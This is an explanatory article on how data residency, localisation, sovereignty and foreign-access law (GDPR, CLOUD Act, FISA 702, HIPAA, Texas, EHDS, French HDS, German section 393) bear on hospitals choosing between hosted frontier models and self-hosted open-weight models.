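# Data residency law and the choice between hosted frontier models and self-hosted open-weight models in health, government and education

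## How hosted and self-hosted models handle an institution's data

Data residency is a requirement or promise to store data in a named territory, such as one country or the European Union. It matters to hospitals, public bodies, schools and universities because the law may restrict their patient files, benefit records and pupils' marks by place, by recipient or by the nationality of whoever can access them. Many of these institutions now want to use large language models, which produce text in reply to text, and they have two main ways to do so. They can send their text to a company, the provider, which runs a hosted model and returns the answer. Or they can self-host, which means running a model on hardware that they own or exclusively control, with no outside party able to read what their staff type. The most capable models at any time, known as frontier models, are mostly available only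 from a provider.

People often claim that residency law and related rules push institutions towards self-hosting. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a publicly funded German guide for smaller companies, states the premise behind this claim, that legal compliance is much easier with local models, above all in healthcare, finance and the public sector. The guide is advice to managers, not a study of what institutions did. If the claim is right, the law may reduce safety, because an institution may end up with a weaker model than a provider would have sold it, and no provider watches for misuse. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), models that anyone can download generally escape central monitoring.

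### Weights, inference, fine-tuning and APIs

A language model is stored mostly as a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets their values over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Inference is the process by which the trained model computes an output from an input, and it ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning that neither prompts (the text users submit) nor answers are stored in the model itself. A patient's letter therefore does not become part of the model when a doctor asks for a summary of it. However, copies can remain in the logs and files around the model, and most practical questions about data concern those copies.

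Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on additional data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on several thousand of its old letters so that the model picks up local abbreviations and the house style.

An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another, wherever the two programs run. A model on a hospital's own servers usually has an API, although people often use "the API" to mean a provider's service on the internet.

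The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and sells access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, as Meta does with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek does with R1. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight from open-source models because most developers who release weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach licence conditions. This difference hardly affects how an institution's data is handled, since the weights and some freely available software are enough to run the model. It matters more that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, so a hospital with a copy can keep running the model whatever the developer later decides.

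### A discharge letter through a provider's API

When a hospital doctor uses a hosted model to summarize a discharge letter, which tells a patient's family doctor what happened during a hospital stay, the hospital's software adds an instruction before the letter and sends both to the provider as one prompt. The provider receives the full letter, including the patient's name, diagnoses and drugs, unless the hospital's software removes identifying details first. The software also sends some account and usage data.

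OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* commits the company to encrypting data in transit with TLS 1.2 or higher, the protocol that also protects ordinary web pages, and stored data with AES-256. Neither protects the text during processing, because a language model normally computes on readable text and the provider's side has to decrypt it before inference can begin. For requests to its American and European addresses, OpenAI uses a service from Cloudflare, a network company, to keep this decryption inside the chosen region. A hospital that uses one of these addresses therefore has its traffic handled by Cloudflare as well, although its contract is with OpenAI.

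The settings that control where inference runs are easy to misread. A promise of data residency does not by itself include inference residency, the promise that the model will also process the data in the same territory. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but in-region inference in only three: the United States, Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland) and, for a handful of models, the United Arab Emirates. If a British hospital selects the United Kingdom, OpenAI stores its data there but may process the letter, and hold it temporarily, in another country. Anthropic's *Data residency* also describes the place of inference and the place of storage as separate settings. On Anthropic's own API, inference may run in any available geography by default. Customers can restrict it only to the United States, at 1.1 times the normal price, and the United States is also the only choice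 for storage. Microsoft's standard option keeps processing within the geography the customer names. Its "DataZone" option allows processing across a wider area, such as any EU member state, and its "Global" option allows it anywhere the model is available. Stored data stay in the named geography under all three options.

OpenAI may keep the hospital's letter after returning the summary. By default, it keeps an abuse-monitoring log, used to find misuse, for up to 30 days and in some circumstances longer. The log can contain the prompt, the response and the results of automatic classifiers. Whether OpenAI also stores a second copy depends on which interface the hospital's programmer chooses, perhaps without considering data protection. The newer Responses API stores the response for at least 30 days unless the customer switches this off. The older Chat Completions API by default keeps no such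 copy of a text request, apart from a short-lived cache. With either interface, usage statistics, billing records and other metadata may leave the selected region.

Some customers can negotiate a contract term called zero data retention. Under this term, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. The term has exceptions and does not cover every model. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Claude Fable 5.2 and several other top models require 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise.

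In the meantime, people working for the provider may be able to read the letter. OpenAI's terms, in a copy captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, limit access to stored API data to specialised outside contractors and authorised employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. At Microsoft, software, including other language models, reviews a sample of prompts when it detects signs of abuse. Human reviewers can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They retrieve it request by request, with a manager's approval, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there. Whether a foreign court or government could also obtain the letter is a legal question, and it is the reason people distinguish residency from sovereignty.

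All of this information comes from the companies' own descriptions of their systems. A hospital can hold a provider to those descriptions by contract, but it can verify little of what they say. Microsoft lets customers who have permission to turn off storage for abuse monitoring confirm the change in their account, where the "ContentLogging" attribute then reads "false". This gives the customer some evidence, but Microsoft also controls the display.

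The hospital exposes more data when it uses a hosted model for more than summaries. To fine-tune the model, it has to upload old letters, which OpenAI keeps until the hospital deletes them or they reach an expiry date the hospital has set. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention for fine-tuning. If the hospital instead uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which its software searches internal guidelines and adds the relevant passages to each prompt, those passages are sent to the provider along with the letter. If it connects the model to an outside company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to any data sent to the tool.

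### The same letter on the hospital's own server

To self-host, the hospital first downloads the weights of an open-weight model. This step involves no patient data. The hospital then needs a machine with enough memory on its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the computing, to hold the model. *Clinical insights* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025), a review of language models in medicine, gives a figure of around 2 gigabytes of GPU memory per billion parameters when each parameter is stored in 16 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion needs about 140. Quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely, can halve those figures. The text being processed also takes up memory, and it takes up more when many doctors send letters at once.

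The software still joins the doctor's instruction to the letter and calls an API, but the call now goes to a server inside the hospital's network. That server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the summary along the same internal route, so the process works without an internet connection. This is the set-up that *Responsible AI in Business* calls on-premise, in which the weights, inputs and outputs all stay within the organisation's network.

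When a hospital hosts a model itself, no outside provider logs its prompts. If the hospital wants a record of who asked what, it has to create the log, protect it and decide when to delete it. The people who could read the prompts are the hospital's own administrators and anyone else it gives access to. That may include a maintenance firm with remote access to the server, in which case the arrangement is no longer strictly self-hosting. Data could also leak through the software that loads and serves the model, although the weights cannot transmit anything by themselves. Microsoft scans the software packages of the models it sells for vulnerabilities that could let data out. A hospital that gets its software elsewhere has to check for these vulnerabilities itself or rely on someone else's checks.

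Fine-tuning a self-hosted model makes data handling simpler, since the old letters never leave the hospital. It also need not be as demanding as the original training. Neveditsin and colleagues describe low-rank adaptation, which trains a comparatively small set of parameters instead of all the weights. Because the hospital has the weights, it can also change the model in ways that most providers don't allow, including altering its architecture.

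To self-host, the hospital has to pay upfront for servers, GPUs and storage, and it needs staff who can run them. When demand rises, it has to buy more machines, whereas a provider's customer can send more requests. With sustained heavy use, self-hosting may still cost less than a provider's fees, according to *Responsible AI in Business*. The hospital also becomes responsible for maintenance. The host of a closed model can correct a fault for all its users at once, as Bengio and colleagues point out, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a correction but cannot make anyone install it.

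### Who trained the model, who runs it and who uses it

The developer trains a model, the provider runs it, and the institution uses it. Phrases such as "giving data to OpenAI" or "using a Chinese model" tend to merge these three roles. One company is often both developer and provider, as OpenAI is on its own API, but the roles can be separate. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own data centres, with no runtime connection to OpenAI, and states that OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts. A hospital that uses an OpenAI model this way sends its letters to Microsoft. A hospital that runs DeepSeek's R1 on its own server sends nothing to DeepSeek, but a user of DeepSeek's online service does send it text. The developer still matters for other reasons, such as what the training put into the model.

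A data processor, in legal terms, is a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. With Claude, which company has that role depends on the service the hospital uses, though its staff might notice no difference. Anthropic is the processor on its own API and for the version in Microsoft's cloud. The cloud company is the processor on Amazon's Bedrock service and for one of two versions in Google's cloud.

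The term "provider" is used in different ways. Microsoft calls model developers "model providers". Under the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk, a provider is roughly anyone who develops an AI system and offers it or puts it into service under their own name, while a "deployer" is a professional user. *Responsible AI in Business* interprets the Act to mean that an organisation running a language model on its own servers for its employees is generally a provider too, even if it has not substantially changed the model. The guide also warns that many of the Act's definitions will become clear only through practice and case law.

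Anyone may run an open-weight model, including companies that rent out computers, so using one does not always mean self-hosting. Microsoft will place the weights of a model from its catalogue on dedicated virtual machines that Microsoft owns and the customer manages. Other cloud companies run open-weight models themselves and charge for each request. The table shows the main combinations, with Llama as the example of an open-weight model.

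| Arrangement | Developer | Who runs the model | Whose machines | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed OpenAI model through OpenAI's API | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI or its suppliers | No |
| Closed OpenAI model through Microsoft | OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft | No |
| Llama as a cloud company's service | Meta | Cloud company | Cloud company or its suppliers | Yes |
| Llama on rented virtual machines | Meta | Hospital | Cloud company | Yes |
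| Llama on the hospital's server | Meta | Hospital | Hospital | Yes |

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server is clearly self-hosting. If it uses Llama as a service from a cloud company, a discharge letter sent to the model leaves the building and another company decrypts it, much as it would with OpenAI. Rented virtual machines are harder to classify. The hospital runs the model and decides what to log, but the hardware is in someone else's data centre, and whether the owner could read the prompts depends on the technical design and the contract.

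Neveditsin and colleagues sort models into "API-based" and "locally deployable", which suits a hospital's first decision but hides cases where a cloud company offers a locally deployable model through an API. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, open-weight models made up over half of the commercially available models in April 2025, but this figure does not show whose machines run them. Evidence that a ministry or university has adopted an open-weight model therefore does not show that it self-hosts.

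## Residency, localisation, sovereignty and foreign access

Data residency, data localisation, digital sovereignty and foreign legal access are separate matters, and a system can satisfy one and fail another. If a hospital stores its discharge letters in Frankfurt, for example, engineers in another country may still be able to open them, and a foreign court may be able to order the company that holds them to hand them over.

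### What each notion demands

Data residency concerns only where data is stored, so OpenAI's option to store data in Britain meets it even when inference runs elsewhere. Residency does not determine who may read the data from abroad or who owns the servers. A residency requirement can come from a contract or an internal policy, without any law requiring it.

Data localisation is a legal duty to keep data, or a copy of it, inside a country. Since 2015, for example, Russia has required companies that collect its citizens' personal data to use databases in Russia. Organisations may send the original abroad if the law requires only a local copy. A ban on export rules out inference abroad and usually remote access by foreign support staff, although a foreign company may still own the data centre.

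Digital sovereignty, the broadest and least settled of the four notions, means control over data and systems that does not depend on a foreign company or state. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) starts from the political scientist Stephen Krasner's "interdependence sovereignty", the ability of public authorities to regulate what crosses their borders, and traces some of the earliest ideas of digital sovereignty to the control of data flows. In that sense, a localisation law is an exercise of sovereignty. Most buyers now want more, including domestic ownership and operation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a state may seek sovereignty in some parts of the AI supply chain and stay dependent on foreign companies in others. Describing a system as "sovereign" is therefore of little use without specifying which parts the term covers.

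Foreign legal access is the power of another state's authorities to compel someone to hand over data. Whether an arrangement complies with a rule against it depends on who holds the data and which states have jurisdiction over the holder, and the server's location may not matter.

| Notion | Storage | Processing | Staff access | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data residency | In the named territory | Anywhere, unless the promise covers inference | No limit | No limit |
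| Data localisation | In the country, at least as a copy | In the country, if the law bans export | From inside the country, if the law bans export | Usually no limit |
| Digital sovereignty | Under domestic control | Under domestic control | Staff who answer to a domestic body | No controlling foreign owner |
| Bar on foreign legal access | With a holder the foreign state cannot compel | The same | Nobody the foreign state can compel | No parent company the foreign state can compel |

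### Roles, sensitive data and transfers under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, imposes no general duty to store data in Europe. It applies to personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified. A discharge letter can remain personal data after the hospital deletes the patient's name if the diagnosis and dates still identify the patient.

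The GDPR gives most of the duties to the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. A hospital or university that introduces a language model is normally the controller. The processor, usually the company that runs the hosted model, may act only on the controller's documented instructions, under a written contract, and needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another company as a sub-processor. If a provider uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its next model without instructions to do so, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. A hospital that self-hosts has no processor for inference, but it remains the controller.

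Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, including data about health, genetics, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception is the patient's explicit consent, and another covers medical care by people bound by professional secrecy. The special categories include a note about a pupil's disability but ordinarily not the pupil's marks. The prohibition and its exceptions apply whether a hospital uses a hosted model or runs one itself. However, Article 9 allows each member state to add conditions for health, genetic and biometric data, and some national rules on where and with whom hospitals may store files are based on this power.

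Under the GDPR, an organisation can send personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only if it has one of several legal bases. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without one, the sender can use other safeguards under Article 46, mainly standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved contract terms that bind the recipient. There are also narrow exceptions, such as when the person whose data it is explicitly consents to a particular transfer.

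The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, treats remote access by a separate company outside the European Economic Area as a transfer, even if no file moves to a server abroad. If a provider keeps a hospital's letters in Frankfurt and an affiliated company in India can open them to fix a fault, the hospital needs a legal basis for that access.

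### How American law reaches data in Europe

The US Congress passed the CLOUD (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give investigators emails that it stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider served with a warrant or another order under American law must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, published by Tech Policy Press, groups the Act with China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. Both laws apply to the provider regardless of where it stores the data. Placing data with a German subsidiary does not necessarily protect it, since the American parent may be able to obtain it. A European company that does enough business in the United States may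 also come under American jurisdiction.

The provider can contest an order. If it loses, the GDPR may still bar it from complying, because Article 48 allows recognition of a foreign order only when the order is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement or another basis in the GDPR for the transfer, the provider has to break either the foreign law or the GDPR.

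In June 2025 Microsoft France confirmed under oath to the French Senate that it could not guarantee to keep data from the American authorities, even data held in France under an offer it marketed as sovereign. European law still applies to such data, alongside American law, so *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter essay, goes a little far in treating the testimony as the end of a "polite fiction" that data in Frankfurt or Paris was under European law. The testimony is good evidence that the American authorities have the legal power to obtain the data, but it does not show how often they have used that power against a hospital or a ministry.

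An order can compel a provider to hand over only data that it holds or can get. For a hosted language model, this mostly means the abuse-monitoring log, any stored responses, and any files the customer has uploaded. If the provider keeps nothing after it answers a request, it has little to hand over later.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gives American intelligence agencies a separate power. McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR, in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, that the agencies use it each year to collect the electronic communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners outside the United States. A federal court authorises the collection for a year at a time, and electronic communications service providers must turn over the material. The legal definition of a provider includes companies that offer the public computer storage or processing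 over a network, which fits companies that host models well. Targets must be non-Americans outside the country, as nearly all patients of a German hospital are, and the duty to turn over material is not limited to servers on American soil. The agencies must be seeking foreign intelligence, so most patient files would not interest them, but a hospital would be unlikely to learn of any collection.

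Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it, but the duty to hand over data continues because existing court orders allow collection until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In November, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the newly elected Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy advocates insisted on major reforms, including a warrant requirement. That requirement is meant to protect Americans whose messages the agencies collect along with those of foreigners, but would change little for a patient in Germany.

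### From Schrems II to the Latombe appeal

Because of these surveillance powers, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has twice annulled an adequacy decision that allowed European data to be sent to the United States. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, brought both cases. The court struck down the Safe Harbour arrangement in 2015 and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in July 2020. In the 2020 judgment, known as Schrems II, it found that American law put too few limits on surveillance of foreigners, including under section 702, and gave them no effective remedy in court. The court left standard contractual clauses in force, but the sender must check whether the receiving country's law undermines them, add safeguards if it does, and stop the transfer if no safeguard is enough.

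President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance and created the Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department to hear foreigners' complaints. Relying on that order, the Commission adopted a third adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on July 10, 2023. It covers only American organisations that join and publicly commit to its principles. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that more than 3,700 were taking part in November 2026.

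Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court is not independent and that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). It found the review court independent enough and held that judicial review after collection could suffice. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by November 19, 2026.

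A newer dispute concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American regulator that enforces companies' commitments under the framework. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to remove an FTC commissioner without cause, but EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and says the whole structure has collapsed. In July the EDPB asked the European Commission to review the framework, and by August Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge.

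US and EU officials disagree with noyb. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments, and that few complaints reach it because several other remedies come first. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework and did not affect the tools in Article 46. Neither side is disinterested, since both officials help run the framework and noyb's founder intends to challenge it. Klingvall's distinction is a fair answer on *Slaughter*, but a weaker one on Latombe's appeal, which concerns government access. If the Court of Justice found American safeguards inadequate in that appeal, a hospital that fell back on standard contractual clauses would have to assess the same safeguards under Schrems II.

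The framework is valid in late 2026, and institutions may rely on it. It makes transfers to participating companies lawful by accepting the American safeguards as sufficient, but the American authorities keep their powers. Even if the framework survives every challenge, it does not help an institution that has to exclude foreign access altogether.

### Territory, provider and chips

Governments that want to reduce this exposure often begin by building data centres at home. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides national control over AI computing into three levels: how much computing capacity is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the accelerators, the specialised chips used in those data centres. The study covered nine leading cloud providers with about 70 percent of the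 world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large connected data centres, had accelerators, and that these regions were in only 33 countries. European cloud companies had a minor role globally but a real one in their own region.

The study describes countries, but its levels also help to sort one hospital's options. Hosting within the country is enough for residency. The owner's nationality affects foreign legal access, because a state can most easily compel its own companies to hand over data. The chip vendor's nationality hardly affects confidentiality, because the vendor ordinarily never sees a prompt, but it does affect sovereignty, since a foreign government can restrict the sale of new chips.

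### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to a German hospital that wants to summarise discharge letters. Each system is assumed to store and process the letters in Germany.

| System | Residency | Strict localisation | Bar on foreign legal access | Digital sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US provider's server in Frankfurt | Met | Met if nobody abroad can open the data | Not met | Not met |
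| European firm's service on a US company's cloud | Met | Met on the same condition | Doubtful | Not met for the machines |
| Chinese open weights on the hospital's offline server | Met | Met | Met | Met for data, partly for technology |
| US vendor's closed model on the hospital's offline server | Met | Met | Met while the vendor holds no data | Met for data, not for the model |

When the American provider hosts the model in Frankfurt, the hospital is the controller, the provider is the processor, and routine use may involve no international transfer. The CLOUD Act still applies, because the letters are under an American company's control. The arrangement is German at only one level of compute sovereignty, the territory where the servers are located.

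When a European firm runs a model on capacity rented from an American cloud company, the customer's contract is with the European firm, but the American company owns the machines and becomes a sub-processor. How much readable text an American order could obtain depends on what the cloud company can decrypt or read. Encryption with keys that only the European firm holds protects stored files, but not text during inference, which runs on the American company's machines. If those machines were in the United States, the arrangement would also fail a residency requirement and need a legal basis for the transfer.

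The Chinese model does best on confidentiality, though it may look like the riskiest choice. China's National Intelligence Law can compel the developer to hand over data, but the developer doesn't hold the hospital's letters. The hospital still depends on foreign suppliers for new versions of the model and probably for its chips, and it has to judge for itself how the Chinese developer's training affected the model.

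American vendors also install closed models on customers' premises. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* lists localised model deployment among the products that companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI sell as AI sovereignty, and judges that such products often change how customers depend on the vendors. If a hospital alone controls the machine and the vendor cannot read the prompts, the hospital is self-hosting, even though the weights are closed. The vendor then has no hospital data to disclose under the CLOUD Act, unless the machine sends it logs or diagnostic data. The hospital still depends on the vendor, because the vendor can decline to renew the licence or its government can forbid the renewal.

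All four systems satisfy a pure residency rule, so it gives the hospital no legal reason to self-host as long as a provider offers storage, and inference where necessary, in the right territory. A strict localisation law narrows the choice of provider and support staff, but a hosted service can still comply. A rule against foreign legal access excludes the American provider in Frankfurt and may also exclude the European firm with its American cloud. According to Tech Policy Press, the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act would push sensitive public work in this direction, with higher costs and near-term capability gaps.

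Even such a rule does not always require self-hosting. A European provider with its own data centres and no American parent or substantial American business could satisfy it with a hosted model. Self-hosting becomes necessary when no such provider offers a model good enough for the task. Even then, the institution needs open weights only if no vendor will install a suitable closed model on its premises.

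## Health data rules and what hospitals have chosen

Health law restricts patient data in four main ways. Location rules limit where an organisation may store or process the data, and access rules limit who may read it. Certification rules allow only audited companies to hold it, and contract rules require certain terms between the hospital and its supplier. Many health statutes combine several of these rules, and general privacy law also applies. The statutes below vary considerably in strictness, but none bans hosted models as such.

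### HIPAA and the business associate agreement

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American health privacy law, works mostly through contracts. It applies to hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and to their business associates, the outside companies that handle identifiable patient data for them. A hospital may send such data to a cloud company once the two have signed a business associate agreement. According to HHS, the US health department, the agreement sets out how the company may use and disclose the data and requires the company to protect it. The company is also directly liable under HIPAA if it misuses the data, fails to secure it or does not tell the hospital about a breach.

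HIPAA does not generally require patient data to stay in the United States. HHS allows a cloud company to store it abroad, provided the company has signed an agreement. Location matters only in HIPAA's required risk analysis, where a hospital should consider, for example, whether hackers are especially active in a country or whether privacy protections would be hard to enforce there. Some hospitals still require storage in the United States, which Revenue Cycle Advisor's *Q&A* (2020), from the trade press, describes as a contractual term and not a HIPAA mandate.

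HIPAA therefore does not forbid hosted language models, although some medical journal articles say or imply that it does. In *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, a Japanese review, Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026) warn that most public cloud-based AI services send patient data to external servers, which may violate HIPAA. That warning applies when a doctor pastes a letter into a consumer chatbot whose owner has no agreement with the hospital, but not when a business associate agreement covers the service. The GDPR also allows hospitals to use hosted models if they meet its conditions on processors, health data and foreign transfers.

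Under HHS's *Can a CSP be considered to be a "conduit" like the postal service*, a cloud company is a business associate even if it cannot view the patient data it holds, so a provider's promise not to look at the data does not remove the need for a business associate agreement. The test is whether the company creates, receives or maintains the data. A provider with zero data retention presumably needs an agreement too, because it still receives the data. HHS last reviewed its answers on cloud storage in the weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They concern cloud services in general, but nothing in them depends on what software the company runs.

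### State storage laws in Texas and Florida

Some American states have added location rules. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* requires hospitals and most other healthcare organisations to keep electronic health records physically in the United States or its territories, including records that a cloud company stores for them. This requirement has applied to both old and new records since January 1, 2026. The Act also restricts access to people who need a record for treatment, payment or healthcare operations. Penalties range from up to $5,000 for a negligent violation to up to $250,000 when an organisation knowingly uses patient data for financial gain. The Act expressly allows doctors to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell their patients.

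The law is less clear on whether a Texas hospital may use a model that stores records in the United States but runs inference abroad. Goodwin's *New Texas Law Regulates Use of EHRs and AI Tools* (2025) finds the Act unclear on whether a company may process records offshore through read-only access. Katten's *New Texas Law on Storage of Health Care Data* reports that an earlier draft would have made the records inaccessible to anyone outside the United States, but the legislature left this out of the final version. The omission suggests that some foreign access is lawful. A cautious hospital can avoid the question by paying for inference in the United States, but it remains open under Anthropic's default setting, which allows inference in other countries.

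Florida's rule dates from 2023 and covers providers that use certified electronic record systems. The *Florida Electronic Health Records Exchange Act* (Florida Senate, 2024) requires them to keep any patient information stored offsite within the continental United States, its territories or Canada. Servers on a hospital's own premises are exempt, but this gives hospitals hardly any reason to self-host because the rule does so little to restrict hosted American models.

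### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is an EU regulation, in force since March 2025, on exchanging patients' records for their own care (primary use) and reusing them for purposes such as research (secondary use). It applies in stages, and ICARUS's *European Health Data Space (EHDS)* gives 2029 and 2031 as the key milestones.

For primary use, the regulation does not itself require health data to stay in the EU. Article 86 lets member states require healthcare providers to store certain records, including discharge reports, within the Union. In its summary of the political deal, the Council of the EU described this as a power to require processing within the Union, but the final article mentions only storage. The difference matters for hosted models because a provider can process a letter in one country without storing it there. Article 90 also allows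 member states to keep or add limits on transfers of health data and on access from abroad.

For secondary use, Article 87 requires health data access bodies, the national offices that will give researchers access to records, to store and process personal health data in the Union. The rule also binds certain trusted data holders and any company working for them, and it covers inference as well as storage. The data may also be stored and processed in countries with an adequacy decision. While the EU-US Data Privacy Framework stands, this seems to allow American companies that participate in it to handle the data. Article 87 does not apply when a hospital summarises a discharge letter for a patient's family doctor.

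### French certification

Under Article L. 1111-8 of the French public health code, a company that hosts patient data for a hospital must be certified as a health data host, known as HDS. The current standard requires the host to store the data in the European Economic Area, and a hospital whose host does not comply has to change its service or supplier, according to the information sheet *Fiche réglementaire Nouvel HDS* (2024). The data may still be accessed from outside the area, but the host must disclose this.

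French health data hosts must publish a page about data transfers and the risk that foreign law could compel access. Hosts with SecNumCloud, a stricter French security qualification, instead state that no such risk exists, according to *Webinaire HDS* (2025) from the French digital health agency, Agence du Numérique en Santé. A decree of March 24, 2026 wrote the disclosure duty into the public health code, with a six-month delay (Clever Cloud, *HDS et souveraineté*, 2026). The hosting contract must also specify any transfer outside the EU or the European Economic Area and the arrangements for remote access, according to the agency's *Webinaire HDS* (2026).

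Companies subject to American law can hold the HDS certificate. Euris, a host, discloses in its *Représentation des garanties* (2026) that one of its suppliers is exposed to American law, but reports no transfer of health data outside the European Economic Area. For another supplier, S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, Euris reports no risk of foreign access in violation of EU law. The Agence du Numérique en Santé states in *Certification HDS* (2026) that it aims to let clients make an informed choice of host. In its *Lettre ouverte HDS* (2024), Outscale, a French cloud company that stands to gain from tighter rules, welcomed the requirements as a first barrier.

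A hospital that runs a model on its own servers for its own patients does not need the certificate, because it hosts data for nobody else. The agency also exempts companies that receive data for a short time to enter, format or digitise it. A provider that summarised a letter and kept nothing might claim this exemption, but summarising is more than formatting, so a cautious hospital would look for a certified host.

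### Germany's section 393

Section 393 of the fifth book of Germany's Social Code (SGB V) has set conditions for cloud computing in healthcare since July 2024. The private hospitals' association BDPK (2026) quotes the section in a paper that calls for changes. Hospitals, other care providers and statutory health insurers may process health data in a cloud only in Germany, another EU state, a state that German law treats as equivalent, or a country with an adequacy decision. The body that processes the data must have an establishment in Germany and a C5 attestation, which is an auditor's report on the cloud security criteria of the Federal Office for Information Security. Since July 2025 this has to be a type 2 report, in which the auditor tests how the controls worked over a period and not just on one date, according to Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer C5-Äquivalenzverordnung*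 (2025).

An American provider with a data centre in Frankfurt, a German office and the attestation can meet these conditions. How strictly they apply is disputed. The BDPK describes one reading under which a service fails if anyone in a country without an adequacy decision could access the data, even in theory. Under that reading, a German hospital could not lawfully use a provider with support engineers in India, even with safeguards that satisfy the GDPR. The German Hospital Federation (DKG, 2025) has also complained that it is unclear which kinds of health data require an attested cloud.

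The BDPK wants the section to require only what the GDPR requires for transfers. It suggested making this change through the health ministry's draft bill for carrying out the EHDS in Germany (Bundesgesundheitsministerium, *Referentenentwurf GeDIG*, 2026). It argues, among other things, that German legislators have no power to go further than the GDPR. Critics quoted in heise online's *Consultants* also consider the rule a breach of the GDPR and therefore inapplicable. Others defend it under Article 9(4) of the GDPR, which lets member states add conditions for health data. The BDPK replies that Article 9(4) covers the grounds for processing health data, not the technical means. Article 90 of the EHDS counts against that reply because it expressly treats national limits on transfers as conditions under Article 9(4).

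The BDPK, a lobby for clinics that want to buy cloud services, argues that European companies do not currently offer language models of the necessary quality and that suitable ones usually come from American providers.

Self-hosting a model avoids the dispute. BVMed's *C5-Testat / § 393 SGB V Cloud-Einsatz im Gesundheitswesen* (2026) explains that a "cloud" under the section means computing on demand from a scalable pool that many customers share. A hospital's own server is not a cloud in this sense, so it needs no attestation. Like the French certificate, the German rule makes self-hosting legally simpler than buying a hosted service, which remains lawful.

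### Strict localisation in Australia and the United Arab Emirates

Section 77 of Australia's My Health Records Act 2012 bars the operator of the national health record system, and the repositories and contractors registered with it, from holding or processing the system's records outside Australia. Information that identifies nobody is exempt. The section does not cover the separate files that a hospital keeps in its own system, where a doctor would normally draft a discharge letter.

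The United Arab Emirates has a broader rule, Federal Law No. 2 of 2019, which forbids storing, processing or transferring health data abroad if it concerns services provided in the country, except where the authorities have allowed it. The rule covers inference, so without an exception a hospital in Dubai needs a model that runs in the Emirates. The hospital can still use a hosted model, because OpenAI runs some of its models there.

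| Rule | Type | Required location | Condition for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Contract | None | Business associate agreement |
| Texas SB 1188 | Location, access | United States | American storage; foreign inference uncertain |
| Florida storage rule | Location | Continental United States, its territories or Canada, if offsite | Storage in the permitted area |
| EHDS, primary use | Left to member states | None at EU level | National law |
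| EHDS, secondary use | Location | EU or adequate country | Storage and processing there |
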